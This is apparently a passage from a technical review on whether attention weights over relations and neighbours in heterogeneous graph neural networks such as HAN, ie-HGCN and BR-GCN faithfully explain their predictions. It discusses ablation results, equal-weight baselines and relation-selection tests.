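The evidence for the neighbour weights is a single case from the ACM dataset. Paper P831 is a data-mining paper from the 2003 KDD conference, co-written by Daniel Barbara. It has five neighbours besides itself in the Paper-Author-Paper channel. P699 and P133 are also data-mining papers, and P2384 and P2328 are database papers. P1973 is a 1981 paper on the cost of data replication, but it is labelled "wireless communication" because the dataset takes its labels from conferences and this paper appeared at a networking conference.

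Paper P831's largest attention weight was on itself. The next largest were on P699 and P133, and its other three neighbours got only small weights. Wang and colleagues explain that P699 and P133 matter more because they belong to the same class as P831, and conclude that the weights identify the meaningful neighbours.

The formula for the weights doesn't fit this explanation well. As the previous section showed, each of the eight parallel calculations ranks two neighbours in the same order whichever node receives their information. Barbara is also an author of P133, P2384, P2328 and P1973, so these papers are all neighbours of one another. If one of the calculations gives the data-mining paper P133 more weight than the database paper P2328 for P831, it must do the same for P2384, which is itself a database paper.

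The weights for P831, including the large one on itself, may therefore reflect a general tendency to weight certain keywords highly, such as those of data-mining papers, rather than how well each neighbour suits P831. One could check this by listing the weights for P2384 as well.

### HAN with equal channel weights

Another experiment in the paper bears on how much the channel weights matter. Wang and colleagues built a variant of HAN that gives every meta-path the same weight, and scored the embeddings of both versions with a simple second classifier, which labels a node according to the five nodes with the most similar embeddings. The table gives macro-F1 for equal weights and then for learned weights, at each share of labels available to the second classifier.

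| Dataset | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 89.04 / 89.40 | 89.41 / 89.79 | 90.00 / 89.51 | 90.17 / 90.63 |
| DBLP | 92.03 / 92.24 | 92.08 / 92.40 | 92.38 / 92.80 | 92.53 / 93.08 |
| IMDB | 50.87 / 50.00 | 50.85 / 52.71 | 52.09 / 54.24 | 51.60 / 54.38 |

Learned weights did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The differences on ACM and DBLP are all around half a point or less, and the paper gives averages over ten repetitions without standard deviations, so it is hard to know how many are noise. On IMDB, learning the weights gained about two to three points at the three larger shares but lost 0.87 at the smallest. Learned weights thus helped most on IMDB, the dataset for which the paper doesn't compare the weights with clustering scores.

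Most of HAN's advantage on ACM and DBLP seems to come from using several meta-paths rather than from learning their weights. A graph attention network using only the best single meta-path scored a macro-F1 of 86.23 on ACM with 20% of the labels. Combining the meta-paths with equal weights raised this to 89.04, and learning the weights added another 0.36. On DBLP the corresponding gains were 1.06 and 0.21.

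Wang and colleagues write that performance on DBLP drops significantly when the meta-paths count equally, because APCPA is much more useful than the others. On ACM, they argue, a simple average works well because the two meta-paths are about equally good. Their clustering results fit this explanation when measured by NMI, which fell from 79.12 to 77.31 on DBLP and only from 61.56 to 61.05 on ACM. The paper's other clustering measure, the adjusted Rand index, compares pairs of nodes and corrects for chance agreement. It fell more on ACM, by 4.94 points, than on DBLP, where it fell by only 1.30.

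The experiment measures how much accuracy the model gains by learning the weights, not how useful each relation is or how much the model relies on it. The equal-weight model is trained separately, so its other parameters can adapt to the fixed weights. On DBLP, it might rely on conferences as heavily as HAN does, even though its weight on APCPA is only one third. A small loss of accuracy shows that very different weights can support nearly the same accuracy, which later experiments with equal weights examine in more detail. It therefore doesn't prove that the original model ignores its weights.

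A second variant kept the channel weights and made the neighbour weights equal. On ACM and DBLP, this lowered macro-F1 more than equal channel weights did, at every share of labels. With 20% of the labels, macro-F1 fell by 1.25 points on ACM and 1.07 on DBLP. This fits a suggestion in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* that HAN's performance may come from selecting neighbours within a meta-path, even when the channel has a low weight. If so, channel weights would give little idea of where the model's accuracy comes from.

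### Channel weights as explanations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HAN's formulas, often outside computer science. Naseri, Hiemisch and colleagues (2026), in *A pan-viral map of host dependency factors from multi-omics integration*, apply them to find human proteins that viruses need to replicate. Their four meta-paths connect human proteins directly or through viral proteins. They describe the weights as how much each meta-path should influence the final embedding. They also limit how many neighbours each path can supply, so that the most common paths don't bias the weights. This sensible precaution implies that a weight can reflect how common a relation is as well as how informative it is. In their best-known combination of models, HAN's prediction is one of two inputs to a final classifier, so a meta-path's weight is several steps removed from the output.

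Other papers go further and use the weights to explain the model's decisions. In *CoupleMDA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) predict links between diseases and microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes. For each candidate pair, their model computes attention weights over 13 types of path that can connect a microRNA to a disease. They take a higher weight to mean that a path type contributes more to the model's decision. For true links, the path through messenger RNA had the highest weight, followed by the paths through drugs and through circular RNA. They consider this consistent with biology because the messenger-RNA path has richer connections in the graph.

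Agreement with biology makes the explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. CoupleMDA could base its predictions on something other than the paths, since its final step also receives the product of the two nodes' own embeddings, which the path weights don't multiply. For false links, the weights were nearly uniform. The paper suggests that the model may have captured too little structure, or that such pairs have no connecting paths at all, in which case there would be nothing to weight. The paper's ablations remove the whole mechanism for connecting paths or replace other components of the model. None deletes a single type of path from the trained model, which would be needed to support the claim about contributions.

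Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM-aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning*, use attention weights to infer what their model, ELLA, has learned. ELLA uses a large language model to encode relations, then computes attention weights over relation types at distances of one, two and three steps. On IMDB, the weights for films were higher on actors than on directors at one and three steps, possibly because there are more actors in the data and they carry more information. At two steps, the weight concentrated on other films. Li, Zheng and colleagues point out that no path of exactly two steps leads from a film to an actor or a director, so those relations were uninformative at that distance.

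The result at two steps is a useful but easy check, because the weights moved away from relations that contained no information. It doesn't help with actors and directors at one step, where both relations contain information. The weights also settled into the same pattern as training went on, which the paper takes as a sign that the model reliably learned the structure of the graph. Stable weights can still differ from how much the model relies on a relation, as in the worked example, where a channel with a weight of 0.20 supplied two thirds of the output. ELLA's ablations change how the model encodes relations, separates distances and words its prompts, but none deletes a relation from the trained model.

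Some authors infer the meaning of the weights from accuracy alone. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Attention based Heterogeneous Hypergraph Neural Network*, reuse HAN's channel score in a model whose edges can join more than two nodes. They report that the F1 score fell by 0.8% on DBLP when they replaced the channel attention with concatenation, which places the channel embeddings side by side. From this and similar drops on the other datasets, they conclude that attention improves the model by giving more weight to informative relations than to unimportant ones. But they report no channel weights, so a reader can't check which relations had more weight. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper's table lists a drop of about ten points on DBLP for the concatenation variant and the smaller drop for a different variant.

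*Heterogeneous network drug-target interaction prediction model based on graph wavelet transform* also reports accuracy first, then plots the average channel weights to interpret the model. Its channel attention had an AUC of 0.966, against 0.955 to 0.959 for four other kinds of attention. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one.) The reported spread for channel attention was 0.016, larger than its lead over any of the others. If five kinds of attention predict almost equally well, accuracy gives little reason to trust one kind's weights over another's. A deletion test on each trained model would compare the weights more directly.

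## What happens when the weights over relations are made equal

If a model predicts just as well with equal channel weights as with learned ones, the learned weights look like a poor explanation of its predictions. Wang and colleagues tested a variant of HAN with equal weights and got mixed results. The reasoning behind this test comes from a 2019 dispute over text classification models, whose attention weights apply to words instead of relations.

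### The dispute over attention in text models

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies a network that reads a text in both directions and computes a vector for each word, so each vector also contains information about the surrounding words. The network then passes a weighted sum of these vectors to a classifier, just as HAN does with the vectors of its channels.

One argument is that attention weights that faithfully explain a model's predictions should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the predictions.

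To check the first point, they measured each word's importance by its gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings from attention, gradients and word removal using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and −1 if they disagree on every one. On IMDB film reviews (a text dataset, not the film graph), tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs of words. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

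Attention and gradients agreed much more closely in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step, with a tau of about 0.65 on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is weaker when a network mixes words before that step, because a weight on the vector for "waste" is then partly a weight on the words around it.

For the second point, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing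 the weights usually changed the prediction. They think this is because a few words in these records are strong evidence of diabetes.

They also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, that the model itself might never produce the alternative weights, and that one prediction can have several valid explanations.

### Equal weights and repeated training as baselines

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand breaks a connection that training created. An average film review also has 179 words, and hence 179 weights, while the output is a single number. The search can therefore easily find many sets of weights that produce the same number,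 especially if it can choose a new set for every review. They add that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They proposed some simpler checks, starting with a model that must give every word equal weight throughout training. The table shows the F1 score for the positive class.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
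| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learning the weights made little difference in the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two topic tasks from their later experiments.

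Another check was to train the same model with eight random seeds and see how much the attention weights varied. The weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences but varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records were therefore less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while using attention weights that differed from the original's. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original, although its weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So even a model that computes its own weights can make nearly the same predictions with different weights.

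But weights from models of this kind were usually much less useful to a second classifier, which looked at each word in isolation and had to use the weights it was given. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training puts real information about the words into the weights. The scores are evidence that the weights are useful for the task, but they don't show whether the first model relies on the words with high weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful account of a model from its attention.

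### From 179 words to two channels

Some of these arguments change when there are only two or three weights. Suppose a film model has to choose between comedy and drama. Let s_D be the score for comedy minus the score for drama when the classifier receives only the director channel, and let s_A be the same for the actor channel. If the director channel has weight β, the combined score is

β s_D + (1 − β) s_A

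Only one number, β, is free, and unless s_D and s_A are equal, no other value of β gives exactly the same output. HAN also uses the same β for all films, so an alternative would have to preserve the outputs for thousands of films at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the search has too much freedom is therefore much weaker here. If someone did find very different channel weights that preserved all of a trained model's outputs, the channels would be close to interchangeable.

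Preserving the labels is much easier than preserving the outputs. If both channels label a film a comedy, the model predicts comedy for every β between 0 and 1. New weights can change the label only for films that the channels label differently. With a linear classifier like HAN's, the same is true for three or more genres. If both channels give 90% of films the same label, no choice of weights can change more than 10% of the predictions.

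The mixing problem is also smaller in a one-layer HAN, because each channel contains only the film itself and the films that the channel's meta-path reaches. In a network with several layers, each node's representation already mixes all the relations after the first layer, much as the text model's vectors mix words.

Rank correlations are of little use with so few channels. With two, Kendall's tau can only be 1 or −1, and random weights give 1 half the time. The equal-weight baseline and the comparison across seeds work for channels just as they do for words.

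### Learned and equal weights on IMDB and DBLP

In *GCN for HIN via Implicit Utilization of Attention and Meta-paths*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2020) compared learned and equal channel weights in HAN and MAGNN. MAGNN is a later model that also uses the nodes in the middle of a meta-path, such as the actor two films share. They trained the two versions of each model separately. A second classifier then predicted the classes from the embeddings, using 5% to 80% of the labels. The table gives the average macro-F1 over these percentages.

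| Dataset | Model | Learned channel weights | Macro-F1, learned | Macro-F1, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | HAN | directors 0.78, actors 0.22 | 57.67 | 58.93 |
| IMDB | MAGNN | directors 0.57, actors 0.43 | 57.60 | 58.30 |
| DBLP | HAN | co-authors 0.258, venues 0.736, terms 0.006 | 92.69 | 92.47 |
| DBLP | MAGNN | co-authors 0.022, venues 0.969, terms 0.009 | 93.19 | 90.42 |

On IMDB, HAN gave the director relation much more weight and scored 0.6 to 1.9 points lower than with equal weights, at every share of labels given to the second classifier. On DBLP, learning the weights helped only slightly, and equal weights did a little better when the second classifier had 5% or 10% of the labels. The paper gives no standard deviations, so differences as small as those on DBLP could be noise.

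Equal weights seriously hurt performance only for MAGNN on DBLP. The drop was 4.9 points when the second classifier had 5% of the labels, but only 1.2 points when it had 80%. The equal-weight embeddings probably still contained most of the information about research areas, but in a form that was harder for the classifier to learn from with few examples.

Jin and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to overfitting, in which a model adapts to peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. As HAN trained, they plotted its loss on the labelled training films and on a separate validation set. With learned channel weights, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss fell and then rose considerably. With equal weights, the later rise was much smaller.

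These curves fit the explanation but don't establish it. They show one comparison on one dataset, and training stops early when the validation results no longer improve, so the final model need not come from the worst part of the curve. It is also unclear how the channel weights would cause overfitting. With the settings in the paper, HAN's channel attention has more than 8,000 parameters. But all films share the same two weights, which sum to one, so on a fixed graph those parameters determine only a single number, which can't store information about individual films. If the parameters make overfitting worse, they must do so by affecting how the rest of the network trains.

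Jin and colleagues conclude that channel attention may fail to evaluate how important the meta-paths are. This is reasonable if importance means usefulness, because 0.78 and 0.22 were not the best weights for predicting genres. But a model that has overfitted to directors still relies on them, so a weight of 0.78 could correctly describe that reliance.

GIAM, the model proposed by Jin and colleagues, can treat relations differently without channel weights. It concatenates the representations from different relations and multiplies the result by a matrix, so each relation has its own parameters. When Jin and colleagues added channel attention to GIAM, macro-F1 changed by at most 0.15 points on IMDB and 0.03 on DBLP. Attention weights over relations may not affect accuracy if a network has other ways to strengthen or weaken a relation.

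### Removing one level of attention at a time

In *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2022) removed the neighbour weights and the channel weights in turn from two models, HAN and Simple-HGN. Simple-HGN, by Lv and colleagues, is a graph attention network that also uses a learned vector for each edge type to calculate attention scores.

Simple-HGN has no separate weights over relations. It applies a single softmax to all of a node's neighbours, whatever their relation to it, so Yang and colleagues had to use arithmetic to separate attention within relations from attention between them. Suppose a film's neighbours are two actors, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and a director, with a weight of 0.3. Averaging within each relation changes the actors' weights to 0.35 each, which removes the preference between actors but leaves their total at 0.7. To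 remove the preference between relations instead, we scale the weights so that each relation totals 0.5, which gives the actors 0.36 and 0.14 and the director 0.5.

The table gives macro-F1, averaged over 20 runs with different divisions of the data.

| Model and dataset | Both kinds of attention | Without neighbour attention | Without channel attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, DBLP | 92.59 | 92.75 | 92.19 |
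| HAN, ACM | 90.30 | 90.61 | 89.78 |
| Simple-HGN, DBLP | 94.15 | 94.20 | 93.77 |
| Simple-HGN, ACM | 93.09 | 93.11 | 92.32 |

Yang and colleagues found that removing neighbour attention raised the score slightly in all four cases, while removing channel attention lowered it by between 0.4 and 0.8 points. They conclude that channel attention is "essential" and neighbour attention is "not necessary". In Wang and colleagues' ablation of HAN, however, removing neighbour attention lowered the score by about a point on the same two datasets.

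The table has no standard deviations, but we can estimate the chance variation from Lv and colleagues' benchmark, where HAN's scores had standard deviations of 0.49 on DBLP and 0.43 on ACM over five seeds. If the runs here varied by a similar amount, two averages of 20 runs would typically differ by about 0.15 through chance alone. So HAN's drops of 0.40 and 0.52 are probably real, but they are small.

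Yang and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the models after removing a kind of attention. If they did, the table measures the accuracy gained by learning the attention weights. If they changed the weights in trained models, it measures how much those models depend on them, and a loss of half a point would be remarkably small because the other parameters were not adjusted to the change.

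Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Temporal Graph Neural Network*, found the same pattern in graphs that change over time, stored as a series of snapshots, such as one graph per year. They replaced each level of attention in two existing models, DyHATR and HTGNN, with a plain average. The tasks were to predict which authors will write a paper together (Aminer and OGBN-MAG, scored by AUC), the type of a business (Yelp, scored by macro-F1) and the number of new COVID-19 cases per day (scored by average absolute error, where lower is better).

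| Model and dataset | Both kinds of attention | Without neighbour attention | Without relation attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyHATR, Aminer | 86.46 ± 1.28 | 86.37 ± 0.96 | 84.52 ± 1.48 |
| DyHATR, OGBN-MAG | 89.49 ± 0.65 | 89.52 ± 0.49 | 87.49 ± 0.88 |
| DyHATR, Yelp | 38.89 ± 0.64 | 39.16 ± 0.45 | 37.13 ± 0.84 |
| DyHATR, COVID-19 | 668 ± 56 | 660 ± 39 | 698 ± 56 |
| HTGNN, Aminer | 85.92 ± 0.93 | 85.95 ± 0.64 | 84.56 ± 0.82 |
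| HTGNN, OGBN-MAG | 91.21 ± 0.77 | 91.14 ± 0.95 | 89.45 ± 1.22 |
| HTGNN, Yelp | 36.65 ± 1.13 | 36.87 ± 0.98 | 35.19 ± 1.43 |
| HTGNN, COVID-19 | 555 ± 34 | 560 ± 28 | 601 ± 41 |

Without relation attention, scores on the first three tasks fell by 1.4 to 2 points, and the error on COVID-19 rose by 4% to 8%. With only five runs each, some of these differences could individually be due to chance, especially DyHATR's on COVID-19, but all eight go in the same direction. Removing neighbour attention made almost no difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that neighbours of the same type are more alike than neighbours of different types, so there is less to gain from choosing among those of the same type.

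The losses are larger than those in Yang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because these models have more relation weights. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' general formula for such models, each node has its own set of weights in every snapshot, whereas HAN has one set for the whole graph. Making the weights equal therefore also removes any differences in them between nodes and between years.

### A network that ignores the types of relation

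Lv and colleagues reran 12 published models with the original code, data and settings, and found that an ordinary graph attention network often did as well or better. This network had seemed weaker in the HAN paper because it received neighbours from only one meta-path at a time. Lv and colleagues gave it the whole graph, without the types of nodes and edges. On ACM it reached a macro-F1 of 92.08, against 90.94 for HAN. A graph convolutional network, which has no learned attention, reached 92.25.

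In their own benchmark, which uses five seeds, the graph attention network also beat HAN on DBLP, by 93.83 to 91.67. On IMDB it scored 58.94 to HAN's 57.74, a difference about as large as the standard deviations. The graph convolutional network scored 90.84 on DBLP, lower than HAN, so simple averaging is not always enough.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about channel weights than the ablations are, because they change several things at once. The simpler networks have no meta-paths, and they pass information through authors and subjects as nodes instead of using them only to connect papers. Their success makes it doubtful that separate channels are needed on these datasets, but it doesn't show whether HAN, which has them, relies on the ones with the largest weights.

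A network can also distinguish relations without explicit types. Lv and colleagues suspect that a node's features often reveal its type. This might explain why Simple-HGN's learned edge-type vectors improved its results so little. Without them, macro-F1 on IMDB fell from 63.53 to 63.04, well within the variation between seeds, and the AUC for predicting links between listeners and artists on Last.fm didn't fall.

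Yang and colleagues found that these vectors largely determined Simple-HGN's attention weights on ACM. The weights were similar within a relation and very different between relations. The two findings come from different datasets, but they suggest that a component can largely determine the attention weights and still add little accuracy.

### "Essential" or no help?

Yang and colleagues call channel attention essential, while Jin and colleagues found that it made predictions worse. Most of the conflict disappears within a single dataset. Yang and colleagues ran their ablation on DBLP and ACM. On DBLP, Jin and colleagues also found that learned weights helped HAN, by 0.22 points compared with 0.40 in Yang and colleagues' ablation. The negative results are all from IMDB, which Yang and colleagues left out of the ablation.

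The IMDB result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' own ablation of HAN, in which learned weights mostly helped on that dataset. The two papers use different versions of IMDB, with 300 labelled films for training in one and 400 in the other. With so few training labels and macro-F1 below 60, such details may well determine whether learned weights score one or two points higher or lower than equal ones.

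"Essential" is also a strong word for a difference of less than one point of macro-F1. It makes sense as a comparison with neighbour attention, whose removal did not lower the score, and as advice on which part of a model to keep. It would be misleading to infer that these models can't work without learned channel weights, since HAN with equal weights still scored above 92 on DBLP in both papers.

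The benefit of learned weights depends on the model as well as the data. On DBLP, with the same meta-paths, equal weights lowered MAGNN's score by 2.77 points but HAN's by only 0.22. HAN may have limited the influence of the less useful meta-paths in other ways, for example by assigning most of each author node's neighbour weight to the node itself.

### Equal accuracy and the trained model

Equal accuracy shows that the task doesn't require learned weights, but a model that has them may still depend on them. Suppose two models classify the same film, with the scores s_D and s_A defined as before. A positive combined score means comedy.

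| | Model with learned weights | Model trained with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (directors, actors) | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Channel scores (s_D, s_A) | 1.00, −2.00 | 1.56, −0.88 |
| Combined score | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Score after deleting directors, old weights kept | −0.44 | −0.44 |

Both models predict comedy with the same score. If we force equal weights on the first model and change nothing else, its score becomes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and its prediction changes to drama. The first model's prediction therefore depends on its weights, even though the second model gets the same score with different weights. The second model's channel scores are larger or smaller to compensate.

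The two models also rely equally on directors, since deleting that channel lowers both scores by 0.78, even though the weight on directors is 0.78 in one model and 0.50 in the other. HAN is less able to compensate in this way because its channels share one projection of the features, but it can still change that projection and the neighbour weights.

A drop in accuracy with equal weights also doesn't show that the largest weight belongs to the relation the model relies on most. Wang, Huang and colleagues plot the weights that their COVID-19 case model assigns for one US state. Over 30 days, the weight on neighbouring states rose from 0.58 to 0.61 and stayed above the weight on the state's own counties. They infer that neighbouring states probably influence the state's case numbers more than its counties do. Their ablations support using relation attention in forecasting, but don't measure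 how the forecast for this state would change without its neighbours.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment on DBLP, HAN and MAGNN rank the three meta-paths in the same order, with venues weighted far above the other two. But the weight on co-authorship is 0.258 in HAN and 0.022 in MAGNN, although both models trained on the same authors and papers. The two weights can't both measure how useful co-authorship is in the data, though each could still accurately describe how much its own model relies on it.

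## Keeping only the relations that attention ranks highest

If attention weights identify the relations that matter, a model that receives only the highest-weighted relations should predict nearly as well as one that receives them all. Two models from 2020 turn their weights into rankings that can be used to test this. ie-HGCN scores whole meta-paths, and BR-GCN ranks individual relations.

### Multiplying weights along a path

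HAN needs a person to choose its meta-paths. *Interpretable and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Convolutional Network* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2020) proposed ie-HGCN, which starts from the plain edge types and builds meta-paths by stacking layers. For each relation, a layer multiplies the representations of a node's neighbours by a matrix specific to that relation and averages the results. A softmax then gives each node its own set of weights for these averages and for its previous representation.

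A meta-path's score is the product of the weights along it. Suppose a graph contains only films and directors, and each film has one director. In the first layer, a film's weights are 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on its director, and a director's weights are 0.3 on itself and 0.7 on its films. In the second layer, a film's weights are 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on its director.

| Meta-path | First layer | Second layer | Score |
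|---|---|---|---|
| Movie (the film's own features) | film keeps its own, 0.4 | film keeps its own, 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Director-Movie | director to film, 0.6 | film keeps its own, 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Director-Movie | director keeps its own, 0.3 | director to film, 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Movie-Director-Movie | film to director, 0.7 | director to film, 0.5 | 0.35 |

The scores add up to one. Director-Movie gets 0.45 because two routes include it. If the director made two films, each supplies half of the 0.35 for Movie-Director-Movie. One of them is the film we are classifying, so half of that score comes from the film's own features.

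Yang, Guan and colleagues prove that a model with n layers, counting the input as one, "evaluates" every meta-path with fewer than n steps. The proof shows that each meta-path has a route through the network and therefore gets a score, but showing that the score equals the meta-path's share of the output requires further assumptions.

One assumption is that the layers are linear, but ie-HGCN applies a nonlinear function, ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. If two relations contribute 2 and −3, the result is ELU(−1) = −0.63. With the weights held fixed, removing the first relation changes the result by 0.32, and removing the second changes it by 2.63.

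As with channel weights, the paths must also deliver vectors of similar size in the direction that the classifier uses for their scores to reflect their contributions. In the film example, if Movie-Director-Movie has a score of 0.35 and delivers a value of 3 while the other paths deliver 1, it supplies 62% of the output. Each path passes through a different series of matrices, so the values from the two Director-Movie paths could have opposite signs and partly cancel, although their scores add.

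To summarise a whole dataset, Yang, Guan and colleagues average each weight over all nodes and then multiply the averages. This creates a third problem, because the result can differ from the average product. If half the films have weights of 0.9 in both layers and the other half have 0.1 in both, the average product is 0.41, but the product of the averages is 0.25.

### The paths that ie-HGCN ranked highest

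On DBLP, the task was to predict each author's research area with a five-layer model, which allows paths of up to four steps. Yang, Guan and colleagues list four paths, all starting at conferences (C) and passing through papers (P), terms (T) or authors (A). The last column gives the score each path would have if all weights within each softmax were equal.

| Meta-path | Routes | Score | Score with equal weights |
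|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 6 | 0.423 | 0.133 |
| CPTPA | 1 | 0.110 | 0.016 |
| CPAPA | 1 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| CPCPA | 1 | 0.074 | 0.016 |

These are the only paths of up to four steps from a conference to an author. Their combined score is 0.70, compared with 0.18 under equal weights, so training moved weight towards conferences.

The order within the table is harder to interpret. CPA has only two real steps, which can fall in any two of the four layers, so its score is the sum over six routes. It would score more than eight times as much as each longer path if the weights were equal, but with the learned weights it scores only about four times as much as CPTPA.

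The three longer paths differ in only one factor, which is 0.94 for terms, 0.80 for authors and 0.63 for conferences. This factor is the weight that nodes of each type assign to papers rather than to themselves, and a separate softmax computes it for each type. The next layer compares the three types directly, and paper nodes assign each of them exactly 0.25. CPTPA's lead over CPAPA therefore doesn't show that the model relied more on terms than on co-authors.

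Yang, Guan and colleagues consider CPA's high score reasonable because the labels come from the conferences where authors published. As with HAN, this is an easy check. They also describe two authors whom the model classified correctly. One is Yoshua Bengio, whose seven papers in the data all appeared at artificial-intelligence conferences. His top path was CPCPA, which they treat as equivalent to CPA because each paper has only one conference.

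The other author, Chen Chen, had three papers at database conferences and two at data-mining conferences, all written with Jiawei Han, who published heavily in data mining. The model predicted data mining, and its top path was CPAPA, which runs through co-authors. If the link to Han explains the prediction, removing the messages from Han while keeping the parameters fixed might change it to databases. The paper doesn't report this test.

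It does report that a two-layer model did very poorly and that adding a third layer, which makes CPA available, improved accuracy dramatically. But the models were trained separately, and the third layer also makes co-authorship and terms available.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range Meta-path Search on Large-scale Heterogeneous Graphs*, isolated the conference path better. They used SeHGNN, which has a separate channel for each path, and averaged ten runs with different random starting parameters. On DBLP, removing the author-paper-venue path (CPA read backwards) severely reduced accuracy, while removing any one of the other four paths made little difference. The conference path alone did almost as well as all five. These results independently confirm that the path is useful, but they are not evidence about the parameters of a trained ie-HGCN.

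### BR-GCN and the museum data

DBLP has few relations to rank, but Iyer, Wang and Sun (2020), in *Hierarchical Attention Models for Multi-Relational Graphs*, used a much larger graph, AM, which describes artefacts in the Amsterdam Museum. It has 133 relations, about 1.7 million nodes and 6 million edges. The task is to sort 1,000 labelled artefacts into 11 classes. Iyer and colleagues removed the two relations that define the classes.

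Their model, BR-GCN, first uses neighbour weights to compute an embedding zᵣ for each relation r at a node. It multiplies zᵣ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵣ, a key kᵣ and a value vᵣ. The weight that relation r gives to relation s is

ψ(r, s) = exp(qᵣ · kₛ) / Σₜ exp(qᵣ · kₜ)

where the sum covers the relations present at that node. BR-GCN uses these weights to add up the values, adds a term for the node's own representation, replaces negative numbers with zero, and sums the results over all r.

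BR-GCN therefore has a weight for each pair of relations rather than one for each relation. Iyer and colleagues rank relations by averaging each one's elements in the attention matrix, but their formula doesn't specify which elements to average. Suppose a node has two relations, and the first gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while the second gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging the weights each relation gives yields 0.5 for both, because softmax weights sum to one. Averaging the weights each relation receives yields 0.8 and 0.2, which at least distinguishes them.

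The workshop version, *Bi-Level Attention Neural Architectures for Relational Data* (2020), defines a relation's importance as a plain sum of query-key products, without a softmax over relations, but reports the same accuracies. This makes it even less clear which quantity produced the ranking.

Iyer and colleagues built versions of AM with increasing shares of its relations, in steps of 10%. They added relations from the highest attention weight down, from the lowest up, or at random. They ran six models on these graphs. Two were reduced versions of BR-GCN, one with only neighbour attention and the other with only relation attention. Another, R-GCN, has separate parameters for each relation but no attention. The table gives test accuracy in percent when relations were added from the highest weight down.

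| Model | Top 10% of relations | Top 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 84.32 | 88.55 | 90.68 |
| R-GCN | 83.61 | 88.47 | 89.29 |
| Graph attention network | 75.25 | 81.90 | 88.52 |
| BR-GCN, neighbour attention only | 85.38 | 87.63 | 89.45 |
| BR-GCN, relation attention only | 84.97 | 88.89 | 90.52 |
| BR-GCN | 85.91 | 89.19 | 92.55 |

In every model, keeping the highest-weighted relations gave the best accuracy, keeping the lowest-weighted gave the worst, and keeping a random selection fell in between. The paper plots the results for the lowest-weighted and random selections but doesn't list the numbers. Its main accuracy results are averages over ten runs, but it doesn't report the number of runs or a standard deviation for the selection test.

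This test covers 133 relations, so it is better evidence that attention weights track usefulness than the HAN test, which covers five meta-paths. BR-GCN reached 85.91% with about 13 relations. Adding the lower half of the ranking still raised the score by 3.36 points for BR-GCN and 6.62 for the graph attention network.

In *Bi-Level Attention Graph Neural Networks*, Iyer, Wang and Sun (2023) repeated the test with a successor model and found the same order. They used AM again, so we still don't know whether the result holds for other graphs.

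### What a newly trained model can show

Three of the six models have no relation attention, yet they also did best with BR-GCN's top relations. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that what BR-GCN learned about the graph can transfer to other models. The result also shows why the test can't measure BR-GCN's reliance on those relations. An ordinary graph attention network's accuracy depends on the selected relations and its own training, so BR-GCN's parameters affect it only through the choice of relations.

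The paper doesn't describe the training on the reduced graphs in detail, but each model was presumably trained from scratch, since the paper describes models learning from each larger selection. This resembles remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test from image classification that deletes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model on what remains. *GInX-Eval*, which does the same for graphs, found that models retrained without many of the top-ranked edges kept much of their accuracy on four real datasets.

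Retraining avoids the unfamiliar inputs that can mislead a deletion test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced ROAR, tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the removals reached the informative ones.

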